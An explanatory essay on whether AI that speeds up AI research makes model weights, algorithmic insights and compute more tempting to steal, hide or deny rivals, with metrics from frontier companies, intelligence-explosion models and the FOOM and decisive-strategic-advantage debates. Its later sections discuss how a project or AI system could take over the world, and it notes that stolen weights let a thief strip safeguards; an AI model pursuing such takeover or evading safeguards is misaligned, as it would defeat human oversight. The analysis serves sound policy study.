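# Whether AI that speeds up AI research changes the stakes of theft and proliferation

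## The argument and the terms it uses

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing and running experiments. Leading AI companies already depend on it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes a 2026 statement in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI had become the main driver of faster progress. Some researchers, companies and officials argue that if AI can build better AI, the things that make such a system work become far more tempting to steal, to hide or to deny to a rival.

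A thief who copies the model behind an ordinary chatbot gets a chatbot that falls behind as its maker releases better ones. Even making money from it is hard. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the scale to undercut OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, by selling access to a copied model. But if the copied model can do the job of an AI researcher, the thief can set it to work on a better model, then set that model to work on the next. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that such systems can keep improving after they leak, without a workforce of talented human researchers.

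Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the same contrast in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He argued that stealing GPT-4 without the recipe for training it would do little for China, while stealing an automated researcher would let China start automating AI research at once, even if it were far behind. This contrast depends on the thief already owning enough chips, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

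### How a frontier model is made and used

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. It is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that represent these strengths are called the model weights, and training sets them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming, where software can check them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions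 of dollars, and the resulting weights are stored in a large file.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model and alter it. One reason to guard weights closely, according to Google DeepMind (2025), is that a thief with access to them can remove most of a model's safeguards.

Compute means the chips and computing time used to train models, run experiments and operate models day to day. Recent models need more compute per question than older ones because they work through a long series of steps before answering. A developer with a fixed stock of chips must divide it among serving customers, training the next model and doing research.

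Chips and data are of little use without know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), defines algorithmic insights as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. The transformer, the network design behind most leading models, was an algorithmic insight when it was new. Better ways of cleaning training data or running a finished model cheaply also count. The definition excludes model weights, raw data and general knowledge that is already public. From 2012 to 2023, improvements of this kind halved the compute that a language model needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. An insight can be held in code, a document or someone's memory, and some are small enough to pass on in conversation.

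A developer can sell access to a model through an app or a programming interface. Customers send requests and receive answers without getting the weights, but they can still use the answers for distillation, which means training another model on them to give it some of the original's abilities. The developer can also publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight, so anyone can download, run and modify it. A third option is internal deployment, where the developer uses the model inside the company. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. The best research system at a given moment may therefore be one that no outsider has used.

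### From helping programmers to doing research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into stages: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Toner and colleagues count any use of AI that accelerates AI research as automation, so a tool that completes lines of code would qualify because it speeds up part of this work. Their definition suits a survey of current practice but is too broad for an argument about theft, which depends on how much of the human researcher's job AI has taken over.

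*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, offers a finer measure. It lists more than sixty tasks at a frontier company and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 2, AI "assists" while a human directs the work and reviews everything. At level 3, it "collaborates", doing large chunks under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a human supervises and approves. At level 5, it is "autonomous", with little or no human involvement.

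An AI model can write most of a company's code while leading much less of its research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's newly merged code in May 2026. That August, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work on Epoch's scale and at least collaborated on more than 90 percent, according to the figures in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*.

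How much a thief gains from a stolen model depends heavily on its level of automation. A model that assists makes good researchers faster, so a thief without good researchers gains little from it. A model near the autonomous end replaces researchers, so the size of the research staff depends on chips instead of hiring. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate how large such a staff could be in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a human researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers. A tenfold margin of error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

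That estimate assumes expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's, and it leaves out the compute all those researchers would need for their experiments. Even so, the difference from the present is large. Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought told Transformer, for its article *When AI starts writing itself*, that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today.

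### The argument in five premises

Different writers put the case differently, but most versions reduce to these steps:

1. AI speeds up AI research substantially.
2. Faster research makes a given lag worth more, where the lag is the calendar time by which a follower reaches a capability after the leader.
3. The speed comes from a few assets that others can copy or take: model weights, algorithmic insights and compute.
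4. The incentives to steal these assets, to hide them and to pre-empt a rival who holds them therefore grow.
5. So does the harm from proliferation, the spread of the capability to more actors.

The speed-up is usually measured by the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than it would with human researchers alone. Some authors expect much more than a constant multiplier. They expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems enlarge the research workforce, the larger workforce produces better systems, and the cycle repeats without more or better chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues consider this possible on the present evidence, but list several obstacles: ideas get harder to find, experiments need compute and data, some tasks resist automation, and a large training run can take three months or more. Experts at the Georgetown workshop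 disagreed about whether progress was more likely to accelerate or level off. A steady multiplier of three or four would be enough for the argument about theft to apply, though the stakes would be lower than in an explosion.

When research speeds up, a lead of the same length represents more progress. At the pace of human researchers, a developer six months ahead has a lead of six months' progress. If AI makes research four times as fast, the same six months equals two years of progress at the old pace. This assumes the lead stays at six months, but it may not once everyone's methods change.

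An ordinary research lead depends on skilled people, whom nobody can duplicate. The new part of the argument is that automation moves some of their skill into a file that a thief can copy. Copying weights or an insight leaves the owner with the original, but chips are physical goods that a rival has to buy, rent, smuggle or seize, and that an enemy can destroy.

The incentive to steal follows fairly directly. The incentive to hide exists because a developer may gain more from running its best model on its own research than from selling access to it, and because any answer it sells could be used for distillation. Pre-emption mainly involves states. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and that rivals who foresee this might threaten or take action before it happens. Theft or attack is still not certain, because even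 a stronger motive has to outweigh the difficulty of the operation and the risk of retaliation.

The harm from proliferation does not depend on who is ahead. A terrorist group with a self-improving model would be dangerous even if it stayed years behind the frontier. Clymer and colleagues propose that this danger becomes acute when AI agents can improve enough within about a year to cause tens of millions of deaths or disrupt key government institutions, with little compute and only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Their definition of "little" allows up to a hundred times the compute that frontier developers use for training, which is far beyond the means of a terrorist group, and they add that AI may never cross this threshold. Companies nonetheless plan for something like it. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a critical level of skill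 at AI research may go forward only if Google judges that its weights are adequately protected or that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the risks.

### Value, concentration and speed of spread

People in this debate tend to conflate the claims that the assets become more valuable, that they end up in fewer hands, and that they spread faster. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes weights as the end product of a developer's entire investment and warns that their theft could erase years of advantage. But the size of the investment indicates how much a thief saves, which may be much more or much less than the value of what the thief can do with the model. Whether the developer loses its advantage depends on how many others catch up and how soon.

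One of these claims can be true when another is false. If a developer published a fully automated AI researcher as an open-weight model, the capability would spread within days, and nobody would need to steal a copy, although the model would be as useful as before. Research power could still become more concentrated than it is now, because each owner could run only as many copies as its chips allowed. By the estimate of Chan, Winter and colleagues, a company with OpenAI's capacity could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, while a university with a thousandth of that capacity could run 20,000.

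If several companies automated their research at the same pace, each company's weights would be worth more to a thief than they are today, but no company would gain on the others. Power might still concentrate inside each company. Chan, Padarath and colleagues note that a company that needs fewer human researchers could leave control over AI development to fewer people. AI capabilities can also spread more slowly while the weights become more valuable, if developers keep their best models in-house, where outsiders can't distil them.

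Keeping the claims separate matters in practice because a remedy for one problem can worsen another. Tight security slows proliferation and protects whoever is ahead. Someone who fears that a terrorist will get a self-improving model would welcome this much more than someone who fears a single company or government with no equal. Clymer and colleagues, who call for strong security, concede that proliferation might strengthen defences against misuse and reduce the concentration of power. Chan, Winter and colleagues likewise say that the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

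Some sceptics of the argument hold that compute matters more than any file, since a thief with few chips can run few copies. Others reply that whatever is stolen soon becomes outdated, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues themselves note that some innovations give an advantage for only weeks. Still others think AI capabilities will inevitably spread and that guarding them only delays this. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, comes close to this view, concluding that export controls and similar tools can delay the spread of AI but may not contain it permanently.

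## How much AI already speeds up AI research

In November 2026, outside evaluators estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The argument's first premise, that AI substantially speeds up AI research, is therefore no longer based only on forecasts. The size of the speed-up is much less certain, because the things companies can easily count, such as lines of code, are only loosely related to progress, and Anthropic has kept much of the better evidence confidential.

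### What the companies count

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from the low single digits in January 2025. This figure counts the lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a figure of 90 percent or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. The 80 percent figure is conservative because the tracing system misses some of Claude's lines and because other software, not people, generated some of the rest.

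A newer measure, which Chan, Winter and colleagues take from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), covers research as well as code. By this measure, Claude led 1 percent of research and development work in March 2026 and 26 percent by August. This is more relevant to the argument because a task counts only if Claude carries it through. But it still doesn't measure how much the work contributes, and a company may well hand over its least important tasks first.

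As a measure of effort, OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, and an agent-workday is eight hours of its running time. By then, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices. Before June, agents ran for less total time than staff worked.

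OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025. The company's compute grew a great deal over the same period, so the agents don't explain all of the increase. In more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human stepped in at least once. OpenAI nevertheless believes it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028. It warns that overall progress probably won't grow as fast as these metrics.

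### Why a share of code is not a progress multiplier

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the amount of code without accounting for quality.

When code takes little effort to produce, people also ask for code that is less valuable. In October 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would become less than twice as productive, because much of the extra code would be of low value. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a human would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic presents this as work that would not otherwise have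 happened, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's usual work. In an earlier staff survey, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work people did with Claude would not have been done otherwise.

Coding is also only part of research. When one stage of a process speeds up, the other stages limit the overall gain, a rule called Amdahl's law. Suppose engineers spend 80 percent of their time on code and AI makes that part eight times as fast. The whole job then takes 30 percent of the old time, with 20 percent for the unchanged part and 10 percent for the code. That makes it a little over three times as fast, and it would be only five times as fast even if coding took no time. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

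The code figures are still somewhat informative. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, started from the eightfold increase and assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before. Under standard economic models, coding agents alone would then have more than doubled a researcher's total effective output. Kwa presents this as a personal opinion, and colleagues disagree with it. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about the quality and concision of each line. Many Anthropic staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, but that doesn't show that the extra code was needed.

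Another approach is to ask the researchers. Anthropic polled 130 of them in March 2026, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as without any AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. In a survey published in May, METR (2026), people reported working three times as fast but estimated that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them. That same month, METR reviewed an earlier risk report by Anthropic and judged the staff survey in it to be weak evidence, citing the sample size and the framing of the questions.

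By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about twelve times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with a weaker model.

Even an accurate figure for one researcher's productivity must still be converted into a figure for AI progress. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic, explains how in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A model's capabilities depend on its training methods and training compute. If each supplied half of earlier progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra gives a range of two to three times as fast.

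Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, so finding methods two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten after several months at the new pace. A tenfold speed-up in labour means that every researcher gets through ten days of thinking, reading and coding in each calendar day. Giving each researcher a team of ten would usually fall short of this, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done.

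Estimates differ on how much AI must speed up researchers' labour to double the pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the figure at about five times, and suggests that the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies about eight. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about forty times. A real fourfold gain in productivity would therefore be nearly enough to double progress by Redwood's estimate, but only a tenth of what is needed by Anthropic's.

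### Estimates of the speed-up in late 2026

One way to avoid the conversion problem is to measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR did this at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026, using about fifteen staff interviews and access to internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

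The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Until the gap is explained, it is too early to conclude that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

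METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez discusses the study and adds that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the speed-up but can't explain why it has lasted.

AI progress has sped up before without much automation, and a new training method can be enough to cause such a speed-up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, roughly when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. METR's baseline period starts in March 2024, so Anthropic's recent doubling comes on top of most of that change.

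A more specific objection concerns compute for research, as distinct from compute for training the final model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips for experiments. Once the extra chips are counted separately, AI's share of the acceleration drops below half. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

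software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and compute stays the same, progress becomes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast, and AI alone has supplied a little less than half of the increase. This matters for theft because someone who copied the model but couldn't match the added chips would get only a 1.46-fold speedup.

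Outsiders can't settle the dispute with what Anthropic has released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how much.

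Anthropic's public position has moved quickly. Its safety policy sets a threshold at overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, where AI is plausibly the cause. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

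On November 9, Anthropic said that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

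### What happens if AI does all the research

A steady doubling would be important enough, but Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound, as in a software intelligence explosion. Whether that happens depends on a race between a growing workforce of AI researchers and the growing difficulty of finding new improvements. Chan and colleagues describe the race with a model that economists commonly use for innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the effective amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

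dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up research. If λ is 1, doubling the staff doubles the pace. If it is lower, the pace rises by less because the extra people partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the level of the software, A, rises. If β is 1, doubling A halves the percentage growth rate for a given number of researchers.

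While humans do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Full automation ties it to A. If better software halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. If it instead allows developers to train a more capable model with the same compute, the researchers become better and not more numerous. Chan and colleagues assume that their effective number still rises in proportion, while conceding that this is questionable. In either case E = kA, where k is a constant. Putting this into the first equation gives

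dA/dt = c · A^(λ−β+1), with c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c · A^(λ−β), which increases with A only when λ is larger than β. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio λ/β. When r is above 1, each improvement makes the next proportional gain come sooner. When r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate, and when r is below 1, that rate falls as A grows.

The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They used the history of three subfields of AI research and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 percent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress would fade.

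Chan and colleagues average the central estimates across the subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so that each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. For progress to become ten times as fast, A has to double about 8.5 times. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. Rounding up to nine doublings, the total is

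4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

After that, five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today.

The result is very sensitive to r. If r were exactly 1, the same nine doublings would take about 40 months, and progress would be no faster at the end than at the start. With r at 0.7 and β unchanged, they would take about nine years. The 17-month figure is also close to the point where the model breaks down. If the doublings kept getting shorter at the same rate, infinitely many would fit into about 19 months, a problem Chan and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that economists have tested such models against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates in question.

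The estimates of r may be too high. They come from years when compute was growing quickly, and some methods are valuable largely because of that growth. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in little runs. A λ of 1.40 is also a little suspicious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with the usual finding that researchers hinder each other's work. Some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from their compute.

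Other errors could push the opposite way. Most estimates leave out gains from post-training. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, though no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace a genius. Ho and Whitfill measured labour by the number of people named on published papers, which could bias r in either direction. An r above 1 is a reasonable central guess, but the estimates are too uncertain to treat 17 months as a forecast.

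The model also begins only once AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues study the period before that point in *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (July 2026). They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems can keep AI progress accelerating without growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. The doubling at Anthropic does not meet this definition, because the company was using more and more compute at the time. Drawing on Cunningham and colleagues' work, Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably getting close.

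### Compute, judgement and long training runs

The most serious gap in the calculation above is that it leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments. Millions of AI researchers with no spare chips could propose ideas but not test them. Under Greenblatt's formula, extra labour always helps to some degree, and a hundred times the labour with no extra compute makes software progress about thirteen times as fast. If labour can't substitute for compute that easily, adding more of it would stop helping much sooner.

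Whitfill and Wu studied this question in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion.

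Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in this way. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. In a test that Anthropic published in April 2026, a team of Claude agents devised ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results, while two human researchers closed 23 percent in about a week. But the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. If that is typical, small experiments will mislead AI systems doing research, as they do human researchers.

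There are some signs that chips are already scarcer than ideas. Anthropic says its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Within a week, the chips assigned to that class of model fell by 59 percent in the research workloads OpenAI examined, and work on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed chips. One week at one company is weak evidence, but researchers there evidently had other experiments waiting.

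METR saw no sign at Anthropic of a serious bottleneck in experiment compute, training compute, algorithms or data over the next twelve months, but it was not confident about this. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's admission that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information. Since Anthropic redacted the analysis, readers can't judge which way the evidence leaned.

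Data may run short too. The supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by training models on their own attempts, which software can check immediately. This method suits AI research fairly well, because an agent can make a change and measure the result. It suits biology less, so a company whose AI research accelerated sharply might see slower gains there.

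Tasks that resist automation are a different kind of obstacle, and the evidence about them mostly concerns judgement. Claude is already very good at pursuing a goal that someone else has set. In a standard test at Anthropic, a model must make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

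Choosing what to pursue is harder for AI. Anthropic collected 129 moments when its researchers had chosen the wrong direction and asked Claude what it would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestions to the human choice 64 percent of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20 percent of the time. OpenAI likewise found that high-level planning is a very small share of what its agents write.

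Anthropic argues that great insights are rare and that most progress comes from trying things, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so AI could speed up research a great deal without ever acquiring good research taste. But the tasks AI doesn't speed up would still limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law), and people who direct ten times as much work may direct it less well. A theoretical study by Davidson and colleagues (2026) found that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if the automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. No one has data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

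Finally, some steps take time. A large training run can last three months, but in the 17-month calculation every doubling from the third onward takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Progress could be that fast only if most of it came from changes that don't require training a new model from scratch. Developers can improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training, and more efficient methods shorten the training run needed to reach a given level of capability. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either would help.

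## What a lead of a few months is worth

Premise 2 is that faster research makes a given lag worth more. People argued about this long before AI did any research. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson of George Mason University and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether one AI project could improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky called this "FOOM". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, according to the definition quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later article that scores their predictions.

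### Whether advances leak or stay local

The book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which keeps its best tools secret and uses them only to build better tools, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. A developer that reserves its best model for its own research does something similar. The nearest real case Hanson could find was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. In 1968 the team publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

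Hanson listed the factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead grows if early wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors buy inputs from each other, share technical standards or find out what the others are doing. He thought such information leaks were the main reason farming and industry spread more evenly than some earlier breakthroughs in the history of life.

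Yudkowsky agreed with the list but expected an AI project to keep its gains. The AI programs of the time had so little in common that an improvement to one was usually no use to another. A program could change its own code far more easily than it could package the change for a program with a different design. He also thought races would become less stable once a project stopped depending on outside suppliers. In one of his scenarios, simulated human researchers run at ten thousand times human speed, so a team that makes an advance fifty minutes before its rivals has almost a year of research time to build on it. He used the scenario, which also assumed factories that build things atom by atom, to make a point about delays, though he didn't believe in it. In the ordinary computer industry, a promising laboratory result is no threat to anyone until somebody builds a factory to produce it.

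He then distinguished three situations. Progress may be smooth enough that nobody dominates even if everyone keeps secrets. It may be steeper, so that a secretive leader pulls away but sharing keeps the others close. Or it may jump so sharply that the next discovery lets one project take over, however much it shared before. Yudkowsky put AI in the last group. Hanson thought the differences between AI designs were temporary, because new technologies usually start out in many styles and then settle on common standards, at which point groups that share improvements would beat those that work alone. He put the chance of a single hand-coded AI suddenly becoming overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent and guessed that Yudkowsky put it above 10 percent.

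Hanson was right about standards. Most leading models are transformers, so a method that helps one has a fair chance of helping another. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that compute has also mattered much more than Yudkowsky expected, but adds that nobody can really move knowledge directly from one language model to another, except by training on the other's outputs. What a model has learned therefore stays with its owner unless someone copies the whole file or distils it, which is closer to Yudkowsky's picture. To settle the rest of the dispute, Hanson later asked believers in a local explosion, in *How Different AGI Software*, to compile a formal dataset of software innovations and show that AI advances come in larger, more general lumps than others.

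### Decisive strategic advantage

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the leading project's lead over the next with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff is shorter than the lead, the leading project finishes it before any other begins. If it is much longer, several projects go through it together. Bostrom thought a lead of months could be enough for the first superintelligent system to stop its rivals and leave a single decision-maker in charge of the world. He also expected a fast or medium takeoff, because AI would do more and more of the work of improving itself. *Superintelligence 6*, which summarises that part of the argument, finds it unconvincing.

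Bostrom calls a lead, in technology or otherwise, a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough for a project, a country or an AI system to take over the world. A leader with this advantage may still not take over, because it may be too cautious or too ethical to try, or may try and fail.

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a slow takeoff, which many people found reassuring, might not prevent one group from gaining a decisive advantage. He started from a forecast by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that the future would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For instance, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete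 by 1860. At 10 to 100 times the pace, a lead of between about four months and three years would be equivalent to thirty years, and technology companies often have leads of that length.

The leader could combine all the public ideas with its own secret ones, while each rival would have only the public ideas and a smaller set of secrets, so the leader would not have to out-invent everyone else put together. Britain tried to protect a similar lead during the Industrial Revolution with laws to keep its technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the blueprints. Kokotajlo thought a company would leak less than an entire economy and would need to keep its secrets for a much shorter time. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four more years to make a bomb. Kokotajlo put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage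 at 30 percent or more.

He compared a six-month lead in such a period to a lead of 15 to 150 years in the industrial era. That looks too high, since six months at 10 to 100 times the pace would equal 5 to 50 years. By his thirty-year standard, six months would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If two identical cars join a motorway three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research speeds up the leader and its rivals alike, like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from that wind, the second car ends up much less than three seconds behind.

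Suppose the leader starts with six months' worth of extra ideas, counted at the old pace. Progress then becomes ten times as fast, nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, and the follower discovers nothing by itself. After a year the leader has added twelve months' worth of private ideas, so its advantage has tripled to eighteen. But the follower now picks up nine months' worth of ideas every month and would need only two months to acquire as many as the leader has now, so the lead measured in time has fallen from six months to two.

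Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead in the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in earlier technological revolutions, especially if one company did about 30 percent of the important research at the start. Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up, but he doubted that a company could do it.

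A reader of the review asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in months, and Kokotajlo replied that it might. If so, the leader loses nothing when its lead shrinks in months, because faster research produces as many ideas in the shorter lead as slower research did in the longer one. No one has the historical data to settle this.

### The arithmetic at a constant pace

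Let m be the progress multiplier and L the lag in months. Each month, the leader makes as much progress as human researchers alone would make in m months. If the follower reaches every level L months after the leader, the gap between them is

gap = m × L months of ordinary progress

If AI makes progress m times as fast as before, a six-month lead is worth 6 months of progress at the old pace when m is 1, 18 months when m is 3 and 60 months when m is 10. If a rival were six months behind Anthropic, and Anthropic really was improving its models twice as fast as before, the gap would be about a year's progress at the old pace.

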